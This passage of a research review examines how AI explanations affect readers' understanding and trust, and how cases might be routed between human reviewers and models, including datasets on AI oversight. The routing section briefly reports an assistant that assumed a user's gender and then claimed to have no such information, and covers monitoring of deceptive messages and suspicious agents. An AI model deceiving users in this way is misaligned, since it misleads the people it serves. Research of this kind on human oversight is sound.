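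To calibrate the simulator, the researchers adjusted it to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far its answers are from the students':

D = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

P is the share of students who gave each kind of answer, and Q is the simulator's share. For the second-to-last row, D is 0.352 × ln(0.352/0.529) + 0.407 × ln(0.407/0.085) + 0.241 × ln(0.241/0.386), or about 0.38. The middle term contributes the most, because the simulator gave far too few wrong answers. For the last row, D is only 0.02.

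Adding "I do not know" made the simulated readers admit ignorance where real students often believed something false. Having them choose at random brought back wrong answers, but those errors didn't come from misconceptions. The simulator still predicted results on individual questions poorly, with an average divergence of 1.93. The close overall match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had adjusted the simulator to fit these same students.

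They next used it to improve articles. A model wrote several articles about each paper, and the researchers kept the ones from which the simulated readers learned something. They trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on these and had people read its articles on 20 topics. Other articles on the same topics came from an agent that used the same model without this training.

| | Agent system | Model trained on selected articles |
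|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Gain | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| Normalised gain | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The difference in gain could easily be due to chance, while the difference in normalised gain was narrowly statistically significant. People chose the trained model's article in 87% of direct comparisons, so their preference was much stronger than the difference in what they learned.

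The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the simulated readers, because the two systems differed in more than the selection of articles. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained on unselected articles. Soós and colleagues made that comparison, but only with simulated readers, which had helped select the training articles. They also report that the simulator was poor at predicting on which topics people would learn more. An AI judge's ratings would not have been a good substitute, because they were only weakly related to what people learned.

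Simulated readers that haven't been calibrated can greatly overestimate how well real readers understand a text. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to read hospital discharge instructions while imagining it was a patient with a certain education, gender or history of medical visits, then compared its answers with those of 96 people.

When people read one long and difficult set of instructions, 30% said it was somewhat or extremely difficult to understand, but none of the simulated patients did. Asked whether they knew the names of their medications or the side effects, some people answered "I don't know", but GPT-4 never did. The difficulty ratings measure how well people felt they understood the instructions, not how many misread them. But a hospital that relied on the simulated patients would have seen no reason to rewrite the instructions.

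GPT-4 was given only a description of the patient. In the experiment by Soós and colleagues, adding descriptions of readers lowered the share of correct answers by less than two percentage points. A description alone was clearly not enough in either study, but the two used different texts and questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference between their results to calibration.

Another option is to use a reader that really is weaker. In *JRE-L* (Jiang, Shi and Luo, 2025), a small model with 1.8 billion parameters takes notes on an article written by a larger one. A third model looks for gaps in the notes and suggests changes to the article. For example, if the notes on "blockchain" are thin, it may suggest explaining technical terms. The researchers had first asked a model to judge readability directly, but its judgments differed little between a passage that explained a technical term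 and one that didn't.

Articles revised this way averaged 10.7 on three readability formulas, compared with 12.0 for GPT-4's articles (lower is easier). Four people rated them slightly more readable than GPT-4's, but the difference was not significant. Nobody tested comprehension, so it's unclear whether the small model had trouble with the same things as people.

### When the readers are mathematicians

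AI systems now write proofs that even specialists find hard to follow. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the First Proof challenge of February 2026, which gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. Evidence on the readability of such proofs comes from mathematicians' accounts, not tests of comprehension.

Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician and one of the organisers, told Scientific American that it was surprisingly difficult to check whether the answers were correct (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Some contained mistakes that he thought no person who understood the terminology would make. When mathematicians read one another's work, they probably assume that someone who uses advanced terms fluently is unlikely to get something basic wrong, but they can't safely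 skip the parts of an AI proof that look routine.

A proof can also be correct but hard to read. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes struggling with an AI proof that settled one of the researcher's own open problems. The proof was well written on the surface, but it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation, and its argument ran through complications that would have made most mathematicians stop and look for a simpler approach. The researcher wasn't sure whether the proof was to blame, whether they were bad at reading such proofs, or whether the problem needed a complicated solution.

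In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis distinguishes the official side of mathematics, where theorems follow mechanically from axioms, from the human understanding that makes it meaningful. According to a LessWrong post about the essay, he argues that AI proofs often lack useful ideas even when correct. His examples are proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Passing the check guarantees that the theorem is true, but the proof may still not help anyone understand why.

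Macbeth (2025) shows what an easier proof can look like, by setting AI solutions to competition problems beside much shorter alternatives. One problem, from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns a triangle with sides a, b and c. The task is to prove that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

Macbeth's alternative is to write down this expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

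Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so brackets such as (a + b − c) are positive. Squares are never negative, so the whole expression can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives twice the left side of the inequality, which completes the proof.

Macbeth describes this style as hard for people to write but easy to read. The proof has few steps, each either obvious or a standard calculation that a computer can do. This is close to ideal for a reader who only wants to know that the inequality is true. But the proof doesn't show how anyone would find the long expression, so a student could follow every step and be no better at proving the next inequality.

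## How AI explanations affect people who must check an answer

People often read an AI system's explanation to decide whether to accept its answer, but a clear explanation can be useless for this. Suppose a system gives 63 as the answer to 182 − 125 and explains that the difference between 5 and 2 is 3, the difference between 8 and 2 is 6, and the hundreds cancel out. Every statement is true, and a pupil who doesn't know about borrowing would find the explanation easy to follow but couldn't tell from it that 63 is wrong.

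An explanation helps her decide only if wrong answers tend to come with less convincing explanations than right ones. Bayes' rule shows how much she learns from finding an explanation convincing:

odds that the answer is right = (share right / share wrong) × (P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong))

Suppose half of an AI system's answers are right, and a person checking them is convinced by 90% of the explanations for right answers and 80% of those for wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that an answer is right only from 50% to 53% (odds of 1 × 0.9/0.8 = 1.125). If the problem is 182 − 125, adding the answer to 125 would be a much better test, because a wrong answer of 63 gives 188 and only the right answer, 57, gives 182.

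Readers can also miss errors because they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that sometimes contained planted errors, and those who agreed more with the model's answer noticed fewer of them. Participants were also bad at noticing missing steps, perhaps because they filled the gaps themselves. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) therefore treats understanding an argument's structure, finding its errors and trusting it appropriately as separate things to measure.

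### False trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, had answered the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw:

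- the answer alone;
- the answer and the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced while working on the problem;
- the answer and a summary of the trace;
- the answer and a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct;
- the answer and a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

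false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

The share of wrong answers that people caught can be calculated from the other results. Half the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected. People who saw only the answer were accurate 53.8% of the time and accepted 60.9% of the right answers, so they rejected about 47% of the wrong ones (2 × 53.8 − 60.9).

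| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 47% | 54% | 47% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% | 44% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 53% | 60% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that they increase false trust. But on their own measure, false trust was highest among participants who saw only the answer. They suggest in a footnote that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations were informative. The group that saw reasoning traces was also as accurate as the group that saw two-sided explanations.

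False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, can also fall even when people accept more wrong answers. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would accept about 61 right ones and 53 wrong ones. With a one-sided explanation, they would accept about 75 right ones and 58 wrong ones. False trust would fall from 47% to 44%, although people would accept five more wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer is dangerous, the number of wrong answers accepted matters more than false trust.

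Two-sided explanations produced the best rejection rate, and greater scepticism does not fully explain this. People who saw them accepted 57% of answers, the same as people who saw the answer alone, but more of the answers they accepted were right. In one example, the correct value of an integral is π²/4 − 2. One reason given against this answer is that a step might have the wrong sign, which would lead to π²/4 + 2, another of the options. The answer contains no such error, but a reader who can do that step has something specific to check.

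The experiment is too small to establish any of these differences. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each rejection rate and about 7 for the difference between two groups. Even the largest gap, between 53% and 42%, could be due to chance.

People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the reasoning traces, but the model that wrote the one-sided explanations had seen only the question and R1's answer, not its reasoning. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace was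 a useful sign that the answer might be wrong.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had information about their likely errors that readers didn't get from the explanations.

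In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none. Each answer came with a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting the wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance.

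Both scores may be low because the researchers varied the statements of confidence regardless of how confident the model was. When they counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Brief, accurate statements of uncertainty seem to have helped more than much longer explanations.

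*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a kind of explanation that had earned high ratings for plausibility, coherence and clarity in an earlier study. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 took the place of human readers, so the results only suggest how people might react. The two models saw forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and estimated how large the error in each would be.

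| | Correct judgements | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Data and explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Data and an explanation of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The explanations slightly raised people's confidence without significantly improving their judgements. Explanations that belonged to a different forecast raised confidence almost as much, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

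The effect was larger when Lukassen and colleagues made the forecasts unreliable by corrupting the consumption figures behind them. The models flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the data, and 15% when they also saw an explanation. The explanations had presented the corrupted figures as if they made sense.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no kind of explanation made them significantly more accurate. In an analysis the researchers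 hadn't planned in advance, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide after reading them.

Explanations may have had little chance to help here, because nobody can tell from a student's study time and absences whether she passed. Even with a perfect explanation, the reader would have to guess.

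### When the reader can check the steps

Explanations can help more when readers can test them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared visual puzzles, where people work out which picture completes a pattern, with verbal logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles, then saw an AI system's answer, followed by an explanation, either in words or as a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the system. They could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the system's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed level after the system's answer but rose after the explanation.

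In two further experiments, a separate group of 20 people received each form of help. The AI system was right on six questions out of ten. In the table, "recovery" means that a person rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one, which is harder than just rejecting it.

| | Accepted right AI answers | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
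| LSAT, with GPT-5's answer alone | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| LSAT, with an explanation by a human expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| LSAT, with GPT-5's explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |

On the LSAT questions, GPT-5's explanations helped people accept its right answers and recover from its wrong ones. People who saw the explanations were more accurate than GPT-5, which got 60% of the questions right, but they still failed to recover from more than half of its errors. The explanations probably helped partly because an LSAT question contains everything its argument depends on, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. With the visual puzzles, checking a verbal description of a pattern may be almost as hard as solving the puzzle. But the explanations for the two tasks came from different models, so the task may not account for the whole difference.

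### Evidence without a verdict

A system can also help reviewers by finding evidence and letting them draw the conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared this with other forms of help for people checking sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

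The comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, while people working without its help judged 67.3% correctly. Nine other groups saw different parts of its output. Each group had about 72 people, who could also search the web.

| Help | All 280 sentences | When the AI verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
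| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

People who saw the verdict and the reasoning did very well when the fact-checker was right and badly when it was wrong, despite on-screen warnings that it could be mistaken. Those who saw only search results and quotes improved when it was right and did no worse when it was wrong. A mistaken verdict may rest on good quotes, and a person who reads them without the verdict can draw a better conclusion. Search results without selected quotes made little difference, at 68.7%, so selecting the quotes seems to matter.

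The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of quotes. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, and only quotes significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance. The harm from showing everything was much clearer (p < 0.001), and it appeared again when the researchers offered people double pay for high accuracy.

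Other studies also support showing people evidence. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations could make people rely more on a model, whereas sources could help them reject its wrong answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used an AI system to check facts considered the underlying evidence most important, whether or not they saw an explanation. With the evidence beside the answer, they also engaged with sources much more than people usually do when given only links.

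Jain and colleagues had less encouraging results with arguments on both sides than Palod and colleagues did. One group saw two full outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This group was 64.9% accurate, slightly less than people without help. Its accuracy didn't fall significantly when the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, but it didn't improve when the verdict was right. These people had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it, and the model hadn't been trained to argue for both sides. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment were short and easier to use, and their readers couldn't look up the answer.

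Help that works for beginners may stop working as they improve. In a later round, when many of the raters had more practice, those without help judged 74.1% of the same difficult sentences correctly. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing the fact-checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The raters' lead over the fact-checker on these sentences had grown, so following it could lower their accuracy more than before.

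## Predicting which cases human reviewers will get wrong

When people and a model err on different cases, one way to benefit is routing, which means deciding case by case whose judgement to use. A good router has to estimate how likely the model and the person each are to get a case wrong.

### Four possible outcomes

For any case, the person and the model can both be right, both be wrong, or disagree in a way that leaves only one of them right. Routing matters only when exactly one is right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of cases where only the person is right the opportunity, and the share where only the model is right the risk. A perfect router would pick a right answer whenever there was one, so

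accuracy of a perfect router = model's accuracy + opportunity

In their October 2026 study, the researchers recruited 416 people online to judge 3,957 items from eight datasets. The judgments included whether an AI assistant had deceived its user, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which statements about a country's customs were true. Three people judged each item without help, and the researchers took their most common answer as the human answer. The table compares this answer with that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stronger models have since replaced.

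| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The opportunity is 12.7%, so a perfect router would reach 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

People and Sonnet tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the opportunity. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13% of items (37.5% × 34.7%) instead of 22%, and the opportunity would rise to about 22%. Pairing Sonnet with a second model instead of people would have been worse, because errors by Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and either model's.

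The 78.0% figure probably overstates what any real router could achieve, because some correct answers are lucky guesses, which a router can't predict. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. At least one of them will be right on about 75% of the questions, so a perfect router would score 75%. A real router would average only 50%, because it would have no way to predict which person was right. About half of the items in the study had only two possible answers. On those about deception, both people and Sonnet scored about 47%, slightly below chance.

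The number of errors people could correct also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several tests of AI monitoring because models already scored above 95%. Easier tasks or stronger models would leave people fewer errors to correct.

### What routers have achieved

Every time a router picks the person over the model, it may correct an error or introduce one:

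router's accuracy = model's accuracy + errors corrected − errors introduced

Suppose a router sends people 60% of the cases that only they get right and 40% of the cases that only the model gets right. With the figures in the table, its accuracy is 65.3 + 0.6 × 12.7 − 0.4 × 15.5 = 66.7%. The router sorts cases better than chance, but it gains only 1.4 percentage points over the model alone, out of a possible 12.7.

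Most of the routers that Shi and colleagues tested used confidence to choose between the model and people. The researchers measured the model's confidence by asking for it or by checking how well five of its answers agreed, and they measured people's confidence in much the same way. One router chose whichever side was more confident. Another chose people whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. A third used a statistical model to estimate from both confidence scores how likely each side was to be right.

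The researchers tried these rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, score adjustment and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the routers averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the model did better on that dataset.

This is a demanding standard, because nobody knows in advance which side will do better on a new dataset. Across all test items, choosing the more confident side raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. That gain was statistically significant, but a perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

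Some of the rules sent few or no items to people. When the model was Gemini, the statistical rule always chose Gemini, so it missed all 418 test items that only the people got right. The threshold rule sent people only 54 of the 3,163 test items.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found a smaller opportunity. On 952 test items, including science questions, long stories and transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. The opportunity, meaning the share of items that people got right and the model got wrong, was 8.9%. This implies a risk, the reverse case, of about 28%, so when only one side was right, it was the model about three times out of four. The best router scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the model alone, or about four items.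 The routers left 93 to 99% of items with the model, and the study was far too small to detect a gain of this size reliably.

People's low accuracy could explain why routing had so little effect in the study by Xu and colleagues. It can't explain the results of Shi and colleagues, because people in that study were nearly as accurate as the model and the opportunity was nearly as large as the risk. Their routers mostly failed because they couldn't predict whether the person or the model was right.

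### What a model's confidence leaves out

A model's confidence is an estimate of its own chance of being right, but deciding whether to send a case to a human reviewer also depends on the reviewer's chance of being right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about each of two cases, while a reviewer has an 80% chance on the first and a 30% chance on the second. The reviewer should get only the first case, but a router that uses only the model's confidence will treat both cases the same way.

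Shi and colleagues looked at items on which Sonnet was uncertain, meaning that no more than three of its five answers agreed. Among the questions about cultures, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 33 such items, and the reverse was true on 17. Among the reasoning puzzles, only people were right on 11 and only Sonnet was right on 17. On these uncertain items, using people's answers instead of Sonnet's would therefore have improved accuracy on the questions about cultures but lowered it on the puzzles.

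The model's confidence is also misleading when it is sure of a wrong answer. In one conversation from the study, an assistant told a user that people of the user's demographic were statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which assumed that the user was male. Asked directly, it then said that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged this without help correctly called it deceptive, but Sonnet was 95% confident that it was not. In the household robot tests, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times to each of 39 unsafe requests that people correctly refused.

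Xu and colleagues tested 39 measures of GPT-5-mini's confidence. The best had an AUROC of 0.81 on a mixed set of tasks. On three datasets about deception, all 39 measures scored about 0.5, which is chance, and recalibrating the scores can't fix this.

A model's confidence can be enough to decide which cases to send to people when people happen to do well on the cases where the model's confidence is low. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people did better than the AI system on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. According to Xu and colleagues, combining the two raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Every item in that study was the same kind of task, so routing didn't require predicting which kinds of question people are good at.

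### Letting a model decide from the content

A router can instead read the case and predict who is likelier to be right. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4-mini, in the experiment that comes closest to asking a language model to foresee reviewers' mistakes. The model read only the question, before anyone had answered it. Its instructions were to choose the AI by default and to choose people only if the question clearly fitted one of five patterns:

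- facts about named people, places or works that anyone could look up online;
- manipulation in a conversation, such as an assistant building up trust to get personal information;
- signs of everyday fraud, such as impersonation;
- slow, mechanical procedures, such as counting the characters in a text;
- judgements that depend on shared culture, such as what people find funny.

Another five patterns favoured the AI, including technical reasoning, finding a detail in a long document, and checking an agent's routine work against its instructions. One version of the prompt added eight worked examples, including a voice assistant that asks a shopper to spell out a banking password, which should go to people, and a laboratory robot that ignores the rules for disposing of solvents, which should go to the AI.

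The table gives the results without the worked examples, in percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied the AI's answers. The first and last columns follow from the study's comparisons of the router with each side.

| | People compared with the model | Router compared with the model | Router compared with the better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply a user preferred | +5.3 | +4.1 | −1.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles | −7.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
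| Facts about cultures | −7.5 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Facts that need a web search | −4.6 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| Whether an AI's message was deceptive | +11.6 | +4.6 | −7.0 |
| Bias and fairness | −31.0 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| Whether a robot should refuse a task | +4.1 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| Whether an AI agent acted suspiciously | −5.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

On average, the router was 1.1 points less accurate than the model and 3.3 points more accurate than people, but neither difference was statistically significant. Its clearest success was on deceptive messages, though sending all of those to people would have improved accuracy more than twice as much. It was more accurate than both the model and people on only one dataset, by one item out of 106. Adding the worked examples changed little.

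The router often treated nearly every question in a dataset the same way. It sent 98% of the web-search questions to people, even though the model was more accurate on them. The router's accuracy on the questions about cultures was within a percentage point of people's, which is consistent with it sending most of those to people too.

The rules may have caused part of the failure. They came from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, who had read the items on which people and GPT-5-mini disagreed. In the web-search questions, people did better on single facts, such as an actress's oldest film, while the model did better on questions that chained several facts. But the router's instructions also sent chains of searchable facts to people. One worked example asks for the lead singer of the band behind a James Bond theme, which takes several searches, and gives "human" as the right choice. Rules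 that followed the earlier finding more closely might have worked better.

The router also applied its rules inconsistently. When the researchers added the worked examples, it switched its choice between people and the AI on 20 of 54 puzzles about who is telling the truth. GPT-5.4-mini described the same puzzles as mechanical procedures when it chose people and as formal reasoning when it chose the AI.

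Routers that read the content found cases that confidence-based routers missed. With Sonnet's answers, the content-based router (without worked examples) caught 191 human corrections that a router based on agreement among answers missed, and missed 26 that the agreement-based router caught. It also replaced more of Sonnet's right answers with wrong ones. Both kinds of router did worst on the three datasets where oversight matters most, which cover unsafe robots, deceptive messages and suspicious agents. In those datasets, all the routers missed the same 59% or so of the available corrections, compared with 3 or 4% in the other five.

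### Learning from records of people's answers

Shi and colleagues also trained a router to learn about people from data rather than written rules. They used 794 questions for which they knew whether people and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had been right. After the model read a question, the router used the model's internal values to predict how much better people would do than the model.

This router sent 95.8% of test questions to people and the rest to Qwen. Qwen correctly answered 36 questions that people would have got wrong, but missed 23 that people would have got right. The net gain over always using people was 13 questions out of about 3,150.

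Its best result was on the reasoning puzzles, where it got 105 of 238 right, compared with 96 for Qwen and 95 for people. It left many of the truth-teller puzzles to Qwen and gave people nearly all the questions about pronouns and cartoon captions. But within each of the five types of puzzle, it did no better than always using whichever of the two was more accurate on that type. It seems to have learned which types of puzzle to give people, without learning to predict which individual questions they would get wrong.

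In a separate test on the items from the earlier study, the researchers trained two predictors of the same design, one to estimate whether Qwen would be right and the other to estimate whether a person would be. The average within-dataset AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.61 for people. The predictor for people was close to chance on difficult science and reading questions (0.52) and better on questions about deceptive or suspicious behaviour (0.65). This predictor was the study's only measure that estimated people's performance on its own, and the researchers did not use it for routing.

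More training data might help models predict reviewers' errors. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, after training, could predict each other's right and wrong answers about as well as their own. A predictor therefore needs no special access to whoever is answering if it can learn from a record of their answers. People may be harder to predict than models, though, because a different set of people judges each case and they may tire or lose interest.

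The model's answer can also be informative, but neither the content-based router nor the trained one used it. In the questions about cultures, people marked each of four statements as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, only people were right on 96 questions and only Sonnet on 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, only people were right on 20 and only Sonnet on 133. Using people's answers only when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have raised accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 1.5 points for the best confidence rule on this dataset. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and it arises partly because 93% of the dataset's questions have exactly one true statement. But it shows that a router can do well when it is built around the kinds of mistakes a particular model makes.

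### Reviewers who have seen the model's suggestions

Reviewers often see a model's answer before giving their own, and this can change which cases they get wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, some people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason. Others worked through a list of smaller questions that Gemini had written and partly answered.

People's overall accuracy barely changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's questions. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong when they had its help, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items Gemini got wrong when they had Gemini's. On the items the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7 points with Sonnet's help and 12 with Gemini's. Sonnet's suggestions cut the share of items that it got wrong and people got right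 from 12.7% to about 7% (34.7% × 20.6%), so even a perfect router would have had much less to gain. In the conversation about eating disorders, two of the three people who saw Sonnet's suggestions agreed with it that the assistant had not been deceptive.

Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They collected the judgements with and without help in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. All the unaided judgements about household robots came from only 11 people. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people, so people got worse suggestions than the models' own accuracy implies.

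Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was uncertain about. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Together, the two studies are good evidence that suggestions help people much less where the model is wrong, but only the observational study suggests that they do harm. Either way, a forecast based on how people judge cases without help may not hold once they see a model's suggestions.

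### Predicting experts' errors directly

Few studies try to predict which cases reviewers will get wrong, and the most direct ones use statistical models built for a single profession. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* (Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) studied 20 radiologists from China and 16 from Australia who read the same 60 breast X-rays, 20 of which showed cancer. The researchers marked every area that contained a cancer or that a radiologist had wrongly found suspicious. They called an area difficult if more radiologists than usual had misjudged it, then trained a model to recognise difficult areas from features such as texture and brightness. The table shows the model's AUROC, which depended on the angle of the X-ray.

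| | Chinese radiologists | Australian radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.83–0.86 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Missed cancers | 0.67–0.68 | 0.51–0.60 |

The model was much better at predicting false alarms than missed cancers, which are usually the more serious error. The second row is also very uncertain because the images included only 21 cancers. The researchers left out the radiologists whose readings differed most from their colleagues', including 6 of the 20 from China in the false-alarm analysis. This probably made the groups look more predictable than they are. The difference between the two countries suggests that a predictor built for one group of reviewers may not work for another.

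Such predictions could help with training as well as routing. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets* (Tao, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed using them to choose practice cases for a particular group of radiologists. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* (Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used the experience and workload of 905 doctors to estimate how well each would read a set of mammograms. Those estimates could help a clinic choose a reader, but not find the images that the reader will get wrong.

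Programmers review one another's code before adding it to a project, and they sometimes approve code with security flaws. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught such a flaw with 374 that missed one, all from Google's Chromium OS project. Reviewers were more likely to catch flaws that were visible in a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size, than flaws that they could find only by running the code or by understanding a larger part of the program.

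A statistical model using 18 features of each code review distinguished reviews that missed a flaw from those that caught one, with an AUROC of 0.91. Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change affected many directories, and less likely when the change was meant to fix a bug. Reviewers who had done more reviews were also more likely to miss flaws.

The score of 0.91 doesn't mean that the model could warn a project about bad reviews before they happen. Every review in the data involved a flaw, while most real reviews don't, and one of the useful features was how long the review took, which is known only after it ends. The researchers found the flaws that reviewers had caught by searching their comments for words such as "overflow", and found the missed ones by tracing later bug reports back to the original code. Some of the differences between the two groups may come from these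 methods.

### Predicting disagreement and reliance

Researchers have tested whether language models can predict where annotators, the people who label data for training and testing AI systems, will disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict, for example, what share of people would label a post as hate speech. If 60% of annotators would say yes and 40% no, a single annotator has a 40% chance of differing from the majority.

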